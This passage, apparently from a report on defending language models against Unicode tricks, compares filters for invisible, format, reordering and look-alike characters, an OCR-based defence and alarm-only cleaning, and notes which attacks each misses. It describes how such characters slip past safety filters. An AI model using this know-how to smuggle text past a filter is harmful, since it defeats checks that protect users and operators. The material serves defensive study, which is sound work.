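Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep certain letters apart within a word, and a related character joins several emoji into one. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a filter that deletes every character in Unicode's "Format" category, which includes both of these and the controls for right-to-left text. Some characters in this category are visible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*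 (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and excluded 105, such as the Arabic number sign, because they had a visible effect. The filter in *DeBERTa-ConPara* also strips accents, which turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). This may matter little to an English detector, but it would damage a translation system.

Boucher and colleagues rendered text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition, so that the model would receive what people see. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most attacks that used look-alike characters. But recognition errors lowered the quality score of ordinary translations by 6.2%.

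A system can also keep the original text and use the filter only to raise an alarm. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and cleaned versions, recording what the cleaning removed, and requiring approval when risky characters appear near code or database queries. It also advises making the safety filter and the main model handle Unicode the same way. None of these character filters would stop "slottery", which contains only ordinary letters.
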